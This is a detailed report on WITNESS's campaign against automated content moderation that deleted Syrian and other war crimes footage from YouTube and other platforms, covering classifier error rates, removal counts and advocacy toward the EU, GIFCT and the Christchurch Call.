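# WITNESS's advocacy on automated moderation that deletes human rights evidence

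## WITNESS, conflict video as evidence, and how automated moderation works

WITNESS is a human rights organisation based in New York that trains and supports people who use video to document abuses. Since 2017 it has campaigned against the removal of war crimes footage by software that large platforms use to find terrorist propaganda. That summer YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos, and large amounts of footage from the Syrian war disappeared from the site. WITNESS and the group Syrian Archive asked the platforms to restore the footage, open their automated systems to outside scrutiny, and keep removed material in restricted archives known as "evidence lockers".

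### WITNESS before 2017

The musician Peter Gabriel founded WITNESS in 1992 with the Reebok Foundation and the Lawyers Committee for Human Rights, a year after a plumber with a new camcorder filmed Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King. In its first decade, according to WITNESS's *Our Story*, it gave activists cameras and taught them to use them. By the mid-2000s many people had cameras, and the harder problem was where to show their footage. From 2007 to 2010 WITNESS ran its own video-sharing site, the Hub. Sam Gregory, its programme director, wrote in WITNESS's *Do We Need a Dedicated Repository for Human Rights Media?* (2015) that the activists the Hub hoped to attract were already on YouTube, and that a medium-sized charity could not keep up with YouTube's new features. A site that carries only human rights video is also an easy target for a government, since few ordinary users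 will protest when it goes down.

In May 2012, YouTube (2012) announced a Human Rights Channel. Storyful, a company that finds and checks social media footage, would verify the clips, and WITNESS would add context. The channel ran for three years before WITNESS turned it into a research project, the WITNESS Media Lab. In *What WITNESS Learned in Our 3 Years Curating Human Rights Videos*, Bair recalled how hard it was to verify videos when the people filming had to stay anonymous, as in Western Sahara. She also wrote that a video of a fatal police shooting in Los Angeles in March 2015 disappeared from the pages of Facebook users who had shared it, and that Facebook gave no explanation.

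WITNESS had worried about such removals for years. In WITNESS's *A Peek Behind the Digital Curtain* (2010), Matisse Bustos Hawkes retold the case of Wael Abbas, an Egyptian blogger who collected videos of police torture. In November 2007 a user flagged one of them and YouTube suspended his whole channel, restoring it only after a public outcry. Police officers had shot the footage themselves, and Abbas was republishing it as evidence against them. In the same month as that post, *Protecting yourself, your subjects and your human rights videos on YouTube* (Padania and Grove, 2010) gave activists advice on keeping their videos online. Padania had managed the Hub and Grove was YouTube's head of news and politics, so WITNESS and YouTube were on fairly friendly terms at this stage.

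Gregory wrote in WITNESS's *Images of Horror* (2014) that nearly 5% of the almost 6,000 videos the group had shared on the Human Rights Channel had gone missing by September 2014. That count includes videos that uploaders deleted or made private, so YouTube removed fewer, though the number is unknown. In his 2015 post, Gregory asked whether YouTube or an independent body such as the Internet Archive might keep copies for investigators, an early version of the locker proposal.

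### Syrian Archive and its dependence on YouTube

Hadi Al-Khatib, a Syrian technologist, moved to Berlin in 2011 and began helping a group of Syrian lawyers who had more video of abuses than they could sort. Global Voices' *Envision a new war* recounts that he and a few colleagues spent three years collecting and checking such files, then launched Syrian Archive as a public database in 2014. Its parent organisation, Mnemonic, also runs a sister project for Yemen. Verification is slow, and Niezen's *Open-Source Justice* reports that staff had fully verified about six thousand of some three million items. For each clip, they try to establish the source, place and time, using landmarks, weather, uniforms and plant growth.

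Syrians relied on YouTube because they had few other outlets. The government largely barred foreign media after unrest began in March 2011, so residents filmed events themselves and formed local media groups, each with its own channel. In a 2019 paper that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published jointly with Syrian Archive and WITNESS, Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues quote activists who recalled that the established channels had refused their videos. YouTube was free and had a worldwide audience. People also used it as storage, although it had never promised to serve that purpose. Those who uploaded a clip from their phone and then lost the phone had no other copy. Syrian Archive estimated that 90% of its own files came from Facebook and YouTube, and it could save only what it found before the platforms took it down. Al Khatib told Global Voices that he had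 no idea how much footage the platforms rejected before anybody saw it.

### Two cases that used social media video

On 15 August 2017, the International Criminal Court ordered the arrest of Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a commander in the Al-Saiqa Brigade, an elite Libyan unit. In the *Warrant of Arrest* (2017), the judges found that he appeared responsible for killing 33 people in seven incidents in and around Benghazi. They described each incident from a video on social media. In the last video, Al-Werfalli reads out what he calls a decree, gives the date as 17 July 2017, and orders gunmen to fire on rows of kneeling men in orange jumpsuits, and twenty people die. The video went online on 23 July, the prosecutor applied for a warrant on 1 August, and the judges granted it two weeks later.

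Besides the video, the judges had witness interviews, internal orders and reports by international organisations. Who posted the clips is less clear than campaigners have suggested. Al Jaloud and colleagues wrote that they came from Al-Werfalli's own profiles, but the judges made no such finding, and a legal commentator noted that a third party might have posted them (Opinio Juris, *And So It Begins… Social Media Evidence In An ICC Arrest Warrant*, 2017). Because the footage was public, outsiders could analyse it. According to Niezen, volunteers led by the investigative group Bellingcat helped establish where the killing took place. No trial tested this evidence. A warrant requires only "reasonable grounds to believe", and the court closed the case in 2022, more than a year after reports that gunmen had shot Al-Werfalli dead (JusticeInfo, *ICC says Libya militia suspect dead, drops case*,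 2022).

The Swedish case did go to trial, and in February 2017 a Stockholm court sentenced a former Syrian rebel to life in prison for taking part in the execution of seven captured government soldiers in Idlib province in May 2012. Eurojust (2017), the European Union's agency for judicial cooperation, provided an anonymised translation of the judgments, but the press had already identified the man as Haisam Omar Sakhanh, including JusticeInfo in *Sweden jails Syrian over regime soldiers' execution* (2017). He admitted shooting one of the soldiers but argued that he was carrying out a death sentence passed by a legitimate rebel court after a trial.

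The defence had some legal basis, because the Stockholm court accepted that an armed group can, in some conditions, set up its own courts. Whether such a court could have heard this case depended partly on how much time there was. Posts on the rebel group's Facebook page dated the capture to the night before 5 May, and the judges placed the execution on the evening of 6 May. That left just over a day and a half (Al Jaloud and colleagues put it at 41 hours). The Court of Appeal ruled out a fair trial in so short a time and added that a few more days would not have changed its conclusion. An expert witness had testified that rural Idlib had no rebel courts that spring, and the films show a speech about revenge just before the shooting.

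The films came from YouTube. Forensic examiners compared Sakhanh's face with the gunman's, looked for signs of tampering, and counted 70 to 80 shots from nine shooters. The trial court rated the films' value as evidence "very high". Investigators also obtained the upload dates from Google and account information from Facebook through the American authorities. A saved copy of the films would not have supplied those records, which is one reason a private backup does not fully replace the original post.

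The rebel group had posted these films online itself, and the Swedish judges called one of them "the propaganda film". A moderator applying a rule against extremist content would have had good grounds to delete it.

### How a platform decides what to remove

In 2010, YouTube still removed videos only after an employee had watched them. Victoria Grand, then its policy chief, explained the process at a conference that WITNESS reported on. YouTube did not screen videos before they appeared. When a user flagged one as breaking the rules, software set its priority for review based on the amount of bare skin on screen, the flagger's record and the number of flags relative to views. Graphic footage could stay if its purpose was educational, documentary, scientific or artistic. Users could abuse the system, and Niezen describes hackers loyal to the Syrian government who flagged opposition videos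 in the hope that moderators would delete them before investigators made copies.

Machine learning changed how videos enter the queue. A company labels a large set of examples, say several thousand ISIS videos and many more harmless ones, and uses them to train a program called a classifier to tell the two groups apart. In automated flagging, the classifier scores each new upload by how closely it resembles the forbidden videos and flags any that score above a threshold the company has chosen. A flagged video goes to a human reviewer or, if the company trusts the score enough, is removed without review.

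By 2018, software was finding most of the content that platforms removed. Al Jaloud and colleagues, drawing on the companies' own reports, wrote that YouTube removed 33 million videos that year, about 90,000 a day, and that automated processes took down 73% of the flagged videos before anyone could watch them. Those figures cover every kind of violation, including spam. For terrorist propaganda alone, Facebook reported that it found 99.5% of what it removed in the third quarter of 2018 before any user complained.

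A classifier learns whatever separates the labelled groups, and for ISIS videos that may well be black flags, rifles, explosions, or captives on their knees. Much the same images appear when a resident films the militia or an archivist reposts its execution video as proof of a crime. But YouTube, as WITNESS summarised its rule in 2014, generally allowed graphic footage that the uploader framed as evidence of abuse and removed footage that glorified it. The framing might be in the title, in a spoken comment, or only in the history of the channel. Grand said in 2010 that no algorithm would ever work out context, and in 2019 Al Jaloud and colleagues still thought it impossible for machines to do so consistently, and difficult for people. Both judgements concern the software of their time. A program that reads the title and follows the speech has more information than one that recognises flags,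 but a raw clip titled with only a place and a date may not give a machine or a person enough to decide.

The difficulty is worse when propaganda is rare, because wrong flags can then outnumber correct ones. Suppose a platform holds 1,000,000 videos about a war, of which 1%, or 10,000, are propaganda. Its classifier catches 95% of the propaganda and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. That gives 9,500 correct flags and 19,800 wrong ones (2% of 990,000), so about two flags in three are mistakes, even though the classifier has judged roughly 98% of the videos correctly. If propaganda made up 10% of the collection, the same classifier would produce 95,000 correct flags and 18,000 wrong ones. The company can reduce wrong flags by raising the classifier's threshold, but it will then miss more propaganda. It is hard to say how closely real systems resemble this example, because in 2019, according to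 Al Jaloud and colleagues, no major social media company published its error rate.

Human review is supposed to catch mistaken flags. When it fails, the penalty can affect much more than the flagged video. Most platforms suspend repeat offenders for increasingly long periods. YouTube counts violations as strikes and terminates a channel that receives three within ninety days. It also closes accounts it believes are run by a designated terrorist organisation. Termination removes everything on the channel, including videos that no user or program flagged.

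A local news group that posts twenty clips a day about a war will have more than 40,000 after six years. If the classifier from the invented example scans them all at once, it will wrongly flag about 800. Reviewers who correct 99% of those mistakes will still leave eight, and three are enough for YouTube to terminate a channel. Uploaders can contest a removal, but only if they are alive, free and able to read email. Global Voices quotes Al-Khatib on how often Syrian uploaders are none of these.

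Hash matching detects copies of files that a company has already identified. A hash is a short digital fingerprint computed from a file. When a company marks an image or video as terrorist content, it stores the hash so that it can recognise later uploads of the same material without reviewing them again. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube began to share a database of these hashes in 2016 through the body that became the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), and smaller companies use it too. The method is quick and, for known material, far more exact than a classifier. But a hash carries no information about who is posting a video or why, and a wrong entry can spread to every company that relies on the database. WITNESS and its allies later pressed this point in their campaign. An activist who kept a copy of a deleted film and uploads it to a new channel or another GIFCT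 member's site may find it blocked there as well.

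## The 2017 removal of Syrian war videos from YouTube

In June 2017, Google announced that it would use more machine learning on YouTube, training new classifiers to find more terrorist videos faster. Its software had already found more than half of the terrorism-related content that the site had removed over the previous six months. The announcement, *Four steps we’re taking today to fight terrorism online*, warned that footage of an attack might be news when the BBC broadcast it and glorification when somebody else uploaded it. Google wanted people to help make that distinction, and planned to recruit another 50 expert organisations as "trusted flaggers", whose reports it considered accurate more than 90% of the time.

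WITNESS's partners began to report missing videos in July. According to CNN's *YouTube and Syria* (2017), Eliot Higgins, the founder of Bellingcat, noticed that month that YouTube was flagging videos he had posted years earlier. YouTube then suspended his account and later restored it. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties of air strikes, lost at least one video that contained nothing graphic. YouTube restored some videos with an age limit. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, said that nobody knew how much material had been removed.

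On 1 August, YouTube published its first results. According to its *An update on our commitment to fight terror content online*, more than 75% of the videos it removed for violent extremism over the previous month came down before any person flagged them. The figure shows how often software found a video first, but not who decided to delete it. Many later accounts conflated the two steps.

YouTube also reported that it was removing more than twice as many extremist videos as before. If the total doubled while software's share rose from about half to about three quarters, software was finding roughly three times as many videos for removal as in the spring, and users about the same number. This is only a rough estimate because the two shares come from slightly different measures, but it fits what people in the field noticed. YouTube said its systems were in many cases "more accurate than humans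 at flagging videos that need to be removed". The comparison seems to be with people who report videos, and Google had warned in June that many user flags could be inaccurate.

### The Violations Documentation Center and WITNESS's request

Syrian Archive had lost nothing itself, but it alerted WITNESS that YouTube was removing other people's videos. Among those affected was the Violations Documentation Center (VDC), which Syrian human rights advocates had set up in 2011 to document crimes in the war. WITNESS had worked with the VDC since 2012, and Human Rights Watch had cited its records in a report on toxic gas attacks in Aleppo. In August, YouTube took down the VDC's whole channel, which held over 32,000 videos. On 29 August, the VDC announced that it had regained access with Syrian Archive's help.

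WITNESS published a post about the removals the next day, and noted that the VDC's channel was still closed to the public. The New Arab reported in September that the VDC had restricted the channel itself in 2014, after YouTube warned it about graphic content. The group was using YouTube for storage. Few users could have seen the videos to report them, so software probably found them. The 2014 warning came three years before YouTube introduced the new classifiers, and despite its exception for graphic material with a documentary purpose. The VDC's director, Husam AlKatlaby, said the group would stop using YouTube and build its own storage.

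WITNESS asked YouTube to re-evaluate the new system, not to switch it off, and said it sympathised with the wish to remove extremist content. It argued mainly that the removals were self-defeating, because many of the affected groups existed to rebut the Syrian government's propaganda or to catalogue extremist videos as evidence. It also pointed out that even people found the rules hard to apply. Its tone was fairly friendly because it was already working with YouTube to get videos back and was glad that YouTube had restored so many, though YouTube was still removing more every day.

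Keith Hiatt of Benetech, a non-profit that makes human rights software, proposed that Google pause and reverse its recent automated decisions, then test its moderation software on videos from known journalists and human rights groups and retrain it on the mistakes. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *The Responsibility of Technology Companies in the Age of Digital Human Rights*, which included his suggestions, also described the limits on uploaders' appeals. Uploaders could appeal only once against each violation, and if they lost, had to wait 60 days before contesting another strike. Because three strikes within 90 days were enough to end a channel, an uploader who lost the first appeal could lose the channel before being allowed a second. Even if YouTube reinstated a channel, it might not restore all of the videos.

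Much depended on whether someone with a contact at YouTube took up the case. Dia Kayyali, who ran WITNESS's advocacy with technology companies, called this work "rapid response" in *The “Image-as-Forensic-Evidence” Economy in the Post-2011 Syrian Conflict* (Andén-Papadopoulos, 2020). When WITNESS learned that a platform had removed something important, Kayyali said, it immediately asked the company to restore it. Journalists sometimes played a similar role. In June 2020, Baraa Razzouk, a 21-year-old student journalist in Idlib, had more than a dozen videos of daily life, protests and attacks removed. He had not appealed, but YouTube restored 17 of them after a reporter asked about his account, according to the Taipei Times (2020).

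The Islamic State executed Al-Mutez Billah, a 21-year-old citizen journalist, for filming its abuses. Three years later YouTube deleted his page, and his friends could not get it restored because the owner was dead. *Activists in race to save digital trace of Syria war*, a report from the news agency AFP that Rudaw published in 2021, tells his story.

### How many channels and videos went missing

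Accounts of how many channels YouTube removed in the first summer differ by a factor of five. The Benton Institute's *Erasing History*, a summary of an article by the journalist Armin Rosen, puts the loss at some 900 Syria-related channels within a few days. But Al-Khatib, the founder of Syrian Archive, told reporters in September that he had reviewed about 900 groups and individuals and found that YouTube had shut some 180 channels since June. The 900 figure was most likely the number of sources Syrian Archive was watching, mistaken for the number lost. I am also wary of the "thousands" of terminated Syrian channels that Al Jaloud and colleagues mentioned in 2019, because they gave no count or method.

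By September, Al-Khatib's group, Syrian Archive, had persuaded YouTube to restore about 20 of the channels, with some 400,000 videos, and YouTube was still deciding about another 150,000. These 550,000 videos were about one in seven of the 4 million Syria-related videos that Hiatt estimated YouTube held. The restored channels averaged about 20,000 videos each, so the first to return were mostly large collections. If the pending videos belonged to the other 160 channels, those averaged fewer than 1,000 each. Syrian Archive did this work with six people and a budget of $96,000, part of which came from Google.

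Syrian Archive could keep counting missing videos because it saves posts on its own servers. Each month a script checks whether the original address of every saved post still works. By May 2019 the archive had found 206,077 missing videos, including 381 that documented air strikes on hospitals and other medical sites, according to Al Jaloud and colleagues. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* gave larger totals from June 2020, along with figures for the Yemeni Archive and for Twitter posts. In April 2020 Human Rights Watch staff also tried 5,396 links to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube posts that the organisation's own reports had cited since 2007 to support allegations of abuse.

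| Collection | Items checked | No longer online | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian Archive, YouTube videos | 1,748,358 | 361,061 | 20.7% |
| Syrian Archive, tweets | 1,039,566 | 121,178 | 11.7% |
| Yemeni Archive, YouTube videos | 444,199 | 61,236 | 13.8% |
| Yemeni Archive, tweets | 192,998 | 15,860 | 8.2% |
| Links in Human Rights Watch reports | 5,396 | 619 | 11.5% |

Each percentage is the share of everything saved that had disappeared by the date of the check. Jeff Deutch, a researcher at Syrian Archive, told reporters in June 2020 that the figure for Syrian YouTube videos had "roughly doubled" since January, from 13% to 20%, though that is a rise of about half. In March 2021, more than five years ago, Kayyali, who had moved to Mnemonic, put the figure at almost a quarter.

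By then Syrian Archive had helped to restore more than 650,000 videos. This is more than the number missing in June 2020, which is possible because restored videos are no longer counted as missing. About 400,000 were back by September 2017, and about 250,000 more were restored over the next three and a half years. AFP called the restored videos only a fraction of what YouTube had deleted. That may be true, but nobody can confirm it from the archive's count, because nobody knows how many videos disappeared before anyone saved them.

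### How much of the loss was due to the classifier

A dead link does not show who removed the video. Human Rights Watch found that the error messages rarely gave a reason, and acknowledged that some users had deleted their posts or made them private. Some of those users had a motive to hide their footage. In September 2015, the American-led coalition against ISIS posted a video of an air strike on what it called a car-bomb factory near Mosul. Bassim Razzo, who had lost four relatives in the strike, recognised the buildings as his own home and his brother's. The coalition itself, not a classifier, took the video down in November 2016, after a journalist asked about it, and two months later began to remove all its air strike videos from YouTube.

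The 2019 Syrian count also goes back to 2011, so it includes videos lost in the six years before the new software. Some of the missing videos did break YouTube's rules. Woods recalled that the coalition once asked Airwars for a deleted ISIS video that showed civilian harm from a coalition strike. Investigators would have lost that video even if the classifier had worked as intended.

Syrian Archive can count a deleted video only if it had already saved a copy, so its counts leave out other losses. Of the videos its software flagged in the second quarter of 2019, YouTube said it deleted 80% before anyone had seen them. The number that came from war zones is unknown.

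Twitter told Human Rights Watch that it did not remove accounts on the basis of content analysis alone, yet 11.7% of the archived Syrian tweets were no longer available. People delete both tweets and videos, and Twitter had suspended over a million accounts for terrorism, so this figure is not a good baseline for ordinary loss. The rough comparison still suggests that a good part of the 20.7% missing from YouTube might have disappeared without the classifier.

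Sources disagree on whether software or people made the mistakes of 2017. YouTube's *An update on our commitment to fight violent extremist content online*, published later that year, describes machine learning flagging videos for human review. Sarah El Deeb, who covered the removals for the Associated Press, gave the same account in an interview reproduced in Texas Public Radio's *YouTube Inadvertently Erases Syrian War Videos In Purge Of Extremist Propaganda*. According to Human Rights Watch, YouTube said that people checked every such flag until March 2020, when it began letting software remove some videos without review. But Andén-Papadopoulos and AFP both described the 2017 removals as automatic.

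If YouTube's description is right, the classifier selected videos for review, and a reviewer approved each wrongful removal for extremism. A reviewer would also have approved the removal of an Airwars video with nothing graphic in it, which is odd. Perhaps the reviewer was in a hurry, or YouTube did not always follow its procedure. Outsiders cannot tell, because YouTube has not published the decisions.

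If a few strikes led YouTube to close the VDC's channel, the company may have removed most of the footage without software or a reviewer judging it.

The main evidence that the classifier was responsible is the timing of the removals and the kind of videos removed. The first reports came within weeks of Google's announcement, and removals rose as YouTube expanded the system. Higgins's videos had been online for years and the VDC's channel was closed to the public, so users had little reason or opportunity to report either, while software can search a whole back catalogue. It seems fair to attribute the start of the 2017 wave to the classifier and much of the damage to YouTube's review and penalties, but nobody can divide the later totals in the same way.

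Even the removal of a single video can be impossible to explain. In July 2019, Nick Waters, an investigator at Bellingcat, found unusually clear footage of an air strike in Yemen. The video had been online for several years, but the day after he sent the link to a colleague, it was gone. An acquaintance who asked YouTube about it could tell him only that the removal was "certainly not completely random". The Yemeni Archive had a copy.

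YouTube also removes war footage under its rule against violent or graphic content, not only under its rule against extremism. Of the 6.1 million videos it removed in the first quarter of 2020, about 257,000 were removed for promoting violence or violent extremism and about 697,000 for being violent or graphic. A video of a bombed hospital could be removed for either reason.

YouTube has attributed the mistakes mostly to its size. After the removals from Razzouk's account, a spokesman told reporters that a site with so many videos sometimes makes wrong decisions, and that the company acts quickly when somebody points out an error, according to the Taipei Times. Facebook's figures give some idea of how often a company reverses its removals. Between January and March 2020, it removed 6.3 million pieces of "terrorist propaganda" and restored 222,100, or about 3.5%. Only 22,900 of those restorations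 followed an appeal. The true error rate could be well above 3.5%, since that figure excludes mistakes that nobody noticed.

### Ukraine in 2023 and the Palestinian channels in 2025

BBC's *Are tech companies removing evidence of war crimes?* reported that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, researchers again could not tell how much footage the platforms were removing. Ihor Zakharenko had filmed the bodies of 17 people killed by Russian forces in a Kyiv suburb, but Facebook and Instagram took his videos down. In 2023 the BBC tested the platforms by uploading four of his videos from dummy accounts. According to The New Arab's *Tech companies' use of AI risks erasing evidence of potential war crimes*, Instagram removed three of them within a minute, and YouTube removed them within ten minutes.

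This test avoids the main weakness of the archive counts, because the BBC knew the uploader had not deleted anything. The speed also points strongly to software. But four videos are too few to estimate an error rate, and a dummy account has no history that might identify its owner as a journalist or a human rights group. Uploading the same clips from an established news channel as well would have shown how much that history matters. The result also does not show which rule the videos broke, which may well have been the one on graphic violence.

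Saka (2025), in *Youtube's Erasure of Videos Documenting Israeli Human Rights Violations is the last*, writes that in early October 2025 YouTube deleted the channels of three Palestinian human rights organisations: Al-Haq, Al Mezan and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights. This removed more than 700 videos, including survivor testimonies and an investigation into the killing of the journalist Shireen Abu Akleh. YouTube was reportedly complying with American sanctions on groups that had cooperated with the International Criminal Court's investigation of Israeli nationals. If so, it closed the channels because of who owned them, and a more accurate automated classifier would not have saved the videos.

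## WITNESS's campaign for transparency about automated takedowns

WITNESS could ask YouTube to restore a channel it knew about, but it could not find out how the software chose videos or how often it was wrong. It began asking for that information in public. Dia Kayyali told WIRED UK, in an interview that WITNESS excerpted on its site, that the platforms had no outside auditing, "and that's a basic necessity of transparency". Kayyali said WITNESS had "pushed and pushed" for details of the algorithm and still did not have them.

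### What WITNESS asked for

In 2017 David Kaye, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, invited submissions for a report on how platforms regulate what people post. According to WITNESS's *New United Nations report calls on companies* (2018), the group urged companies to audit their machine learning, put "real information about content regulation" in their transparency reports, and keep in regular contact with human rights defenders. The UN Human Rights Council's *Overview of Submissions Received in Preparation of A/HRC/38/35* (2018) records that WITNESS also wanted people to review difficult cases and companies to tell each user what they had removed, why, and whether a government had asked for it. Kaye heard from 28 civil society groups and individuals but only one company, the code-hosting site GitHub.

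In his report to the UN Human Rights Council in June 2018, Kaye wrote that automated moderation should be "rigorously audited". He also observed that weak appeals processes favour the people who flag posts over the people who write them. WITNESS was pleased. Several other groups had also asked for human checks on automation, and Kaye did not say whose submission had persuaded him.

WITNESS and its partners also complained that outsiders could not see the training data. A classifier learns from the labels people give its examples, so if staff had labelled clips of other Syrian rebels as ISIS, the software would learn to flag clips of those rebels too. A company has some reason to keep the data private, since it consists of propaganda and would show propagandists what to avoid. A confidential audit could address that concern, but Al Jaloud and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no third party had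 ever audited the technology.

Error rates are easier to publish but easy to misread. The hypothetical classifier described earlier wrongly flagged only 2% of harmless videos, yet about two thirds of the videos it flagged were harmless. Its owner could truthfully publish either number. An archivist would need the second, preferably calculated only for Arabic-language war footage.

Other groups were making overlapping demands. In May 2018, a coalition issued the Santa Clara Principles, which originally had three main demands. Platforms should publish figures on their removals, notify the users affected and offer a real appeal, but outside audits were not included. Twelve platforms endorsed the principles, including Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, but the coalition later judged that very few had fully complied. Researchers at New America's Open Technology Institute found in 2019 that Google,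 Facebook and Twitter all reported takedowns but explained little about the reasons, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *YouTube takedowns are making it hard to document war crimes* (2019).

WITNESS also wanted the people most affected to have a say, and told companies to look beyond English-speaking and Western European organisations, including WITNESS itself. In an October 2019 video for the New York Times that Kayyali co-produced, Al-Khatib proposed that platforms hire moderators in the countries whose videos they were removing.

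### The letter against the EU's terrorist content regulation

The European Commission proposed a law on terrorist content in September 2018, according to eucrim's *Regulation addressing the dissemination of terrorist content passed*. Columbia Journalism Review wrote that the draft would require platforms to remove such content within an hour and filter out new copies, or risk fines of up to 4% of their worldwide revenue.

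Governments wanted to stop terrorist groups from inciting attacks, recruiting members and teaching people how to commit offences, as the Council of the EU's *Terrorist content online* explains. They also wanted a faster procedure. Member states could already order removals, but typically only during criminal proceedings that involved a judge or prosecutor, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' report *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026).

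On 28 January 2019, WITNESS and 25 other organisations and individuals wrote to the European Parliament's civil liberties committee to oppose the draft. The signatories included Amnesty International, Reporters Without Borders, Syrian Archive and the Palestinian group 7amleh. They argued that the draft's definitions were too broad and that its short deadlines would in effect force companies to let software decide what to remove. They also expected authoritarian governments to copy the law, as Russia was already doing with a German law on illegal posts.

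Their main evidence was the Syrian removals, which they said had produced "hundreds of thousands of false positives". This slightly overstates the record. YouTube's restorations show that it wrongly removed that many videos, but many were taken down because their whole channels were removed, and the classifier may not have flagged them.

The signatories wanted Parliament to start over. The committee amended the draft instead, and the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) called the result "successful 'damage control'" in *Terrorist Content Regulation*, its timeline of the dispute. EUbusiness reported that EDRi and the digital rights group Access Now welcomed the improvements in April 2019 but still saw no meaningful evidence that Europe needed the law. The EU adopted it two years later, and it has applied since June 2022.

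The European Union kept the one-hour deadline in the final text, starting when a platform receives a removal order from a national authority. Material published for education, journalism, art or research, or to counter terrorism, does not count as terrorist content. Platforms do not have to use automated tools, but a platform that adopts them because an authority has found it exposed to terrorist content must have people oversee them. Platforms that act against terrorist content must publish a report each year. Users can challenge removal orders in court and ask the platform to reinstate their posts, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Regulation on addressing the dissemination of terrorist content online enters into force*.

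FRA attributes the added safeguards to criticism from many groups, including human rights bodies, academics, professional associations and the hosting companies themselves. WITNESS's letter was part of that criticism, but there is no evidence that it changed any particular clause.

The exemption would also have done little for the Syrian channels in 2017. It does not mention human rights evidence, so a resident who uploads raw footage would have to qualify as a journalist or researcher. More importantly, YouTube removed the Syrian videos under its own rules. The regulation leaves platforms free to enforce those rules, even against a video that an authority has found not to be terrorist content. In a statement carried by IFEX, a network of free expression groups, critics also argued that the law would encourage automation without requiring it, because it gave platforms an incentive to install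 upload filters.

### *Caught in the Net* and the Christchurch Call

On 15 March 2019, a white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. The video spread quickly, and FRA notes that it has inspired numerous other attackers since. It is perhaps the best case for automated removal, because everybody agreed what the video was, copies were multiplying, and waiting for human review would have let more people see it. In May, the governments of New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments by states and companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online.

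WITNESS commented on the Call before its launch. Two weeks after the launch, it published *Caught in the Net* with the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Syrian Archive. This is the paper by Al Jaloud and colleagues that supplied many of the figures on the Syrian removals. *Caught in the Net* argued that the problem began with the platforms' rules. Because governments do not agree on who is a terrorist, American platforms relied largely on the US State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations, although American law did not require them to delete those groups' posts. Moderators and software then applied a broad rule to posts whose meaning depended on context. The paper also compared GIFCT's hash database with the older databases of child abuse images, which have outside oversight from law enforcement. GIFCT's database had no such oversight, and its member companies decided for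 themselves what counted as extremism.

The comparison is fair on oversight, but an image of child abuse is illegal whoever posts it. An auditor of GIFCT's database could confirm that a video came from ISIS and still not know whether a given copy should be removed.

The paper's three case studies are weaker support for its argument against automation. Facebook deleted a group that favoured Chechen independence, although its own training manuals said the movement was allowed. It removed a journalist's satirical picture of the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah with a rainbow flag, a joke the paper considers too subtle for moderators. Kurdish activists said that Facebook kept deleting posts that broke no rule. The paper does not show that software made any of these decisions, and the first two look like human mistakes. They support clearer rules and better appeals, but the argument against automation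 depends on the Syrian, Yemeni and Ukrainian videos.

On 23 September 2019, Kayyali was one of three civil society speakers at a meeting of Christchurch Call leaders at the United Nations. According to WITNESS (2019), Kayyali said the work was moving too fast for anyone except well-funded, mostly English-speaking and European organisations. Kayyali also said that platforms had spent years on content from the Arab and Muslim world but had expelled notorious white supremacists only in the past year. WITNESS also objected that some governments behind the Call had labelled political opponents and human rights defenders as terrorists.

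WITNESS joined the Call's new advisory network. The leaders announced that GIFCT, whose database no outsider could inspect, would become an independent organisation and do much of the industry's work on the Call.

### The letters to GIFCT

The new GIFCT was to have an advisory committee that included governments, and it invited civil society groups to apply to join. On 25 February 2020, WITNESS and 17 other organisations wrote to Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter to say they would not apply. Human Rights Watch, another signatory, published the letter together with a second one from July.

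The signatories feared that governments would use the committee to get posts removed worldwide under company rules, without passing a law or going to court. Some of the groups might also be receiving money from governments on the committee, or be at risk of reprisals from them. As for the database, they accepted that each member company could decide for itself whether to delete a matching video. They doubted that small companies would, because reviewing every match takes staff. They made three main requests:

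- an independent, public assessment of the risks GIFCT posed to human rights
- an outside audit of the content behind the hashes
- regular public information about how the database worked

The audit would be awkward because a hash cannot be turned back into a video, so an auditor would need the original files. The signatories therefore proposed that GIFCT or its members keep an up-to-date collection of everything the database covered. The collection would also have preserved evidence, but someone would have had to guard a large store of terrorist material.

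GIFCT's interim director replied privately on 3 April. In July, 16 groups, again including WITNESS, wrote to the new director, Nicholas Rasmussen, a former American counter-terrorism official. They said the reply had not addressed their concerns, and that joining the committee would have created an impression of consultation without the substance. They acknowledged that their refusal had left the committee made up almost entirely of officials and academics. Some of the groups joined GIFCT's working groups instead, where they could contribute expertise without lending their names to the committee.

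The first request led to a human rights assessment, which GIFCT commissioned from the consultancy BSR and published in 2021. However, a study of risks does not replace an audit of the database, because it cannot establish how many of the hashes come from evidence or news.

### Moderation with fewer reviewers in 2020

In March 2020 the pandemic sent home the contractors who reviewed flagged posts, and the large platforms relied more on software. YouTube warned that it would remove some videos without human review and would make more mistakes. It promised not to issue strikes for those removals unless it was highly confident that the video broke its rules. Twitter said it would not permanently suspend anyone based on automated enforcement alone. Facebook kept full-time employees on terrorist content but said it probably would not review other disputed posts a second time. WITNESS (2020) gave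 YouTube and Twitter some credit for treating the software as unreliable.

The companies had a reasonable case for automation even with all their reviewers at work. Tech Against Terrorism Europe's *Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Identify Terrorist Content Online* points out that nobody can inspect every upload by hand, though it also calls for human input and oversight. WITNESS did not dispute that there was an emergency, but it worried that companies would find software good enough in a crisis, notice the savings and never bring the reviewers back.

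In April, WITNESS, the Committee to Protect Journalists and the Center for Democracy and Technology sent nine companies a letter with 75 signatories, 44 of them organisations. According to the text in ARTICLE 19's *Coronavirus*, the signatories asked the companies to preserve everything they blocked or removed during the pandemic, record which removals no person had reviewed and which ones users had appealed, publish reports, and later give researchers and journalists access.

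The request was well chosen because the companies had accidentally created a large experiment, applying the same rules with far fewer people to check the software. Anyone with the records could have compared reversed removals before and after March to estimate how many mistakes reviewers normally caught. It is not clear that any of the nine companies made the commitment. The Santa Clara coalition did cite the shift to automation and the suspension of some appeals as reasons to revise its principles.

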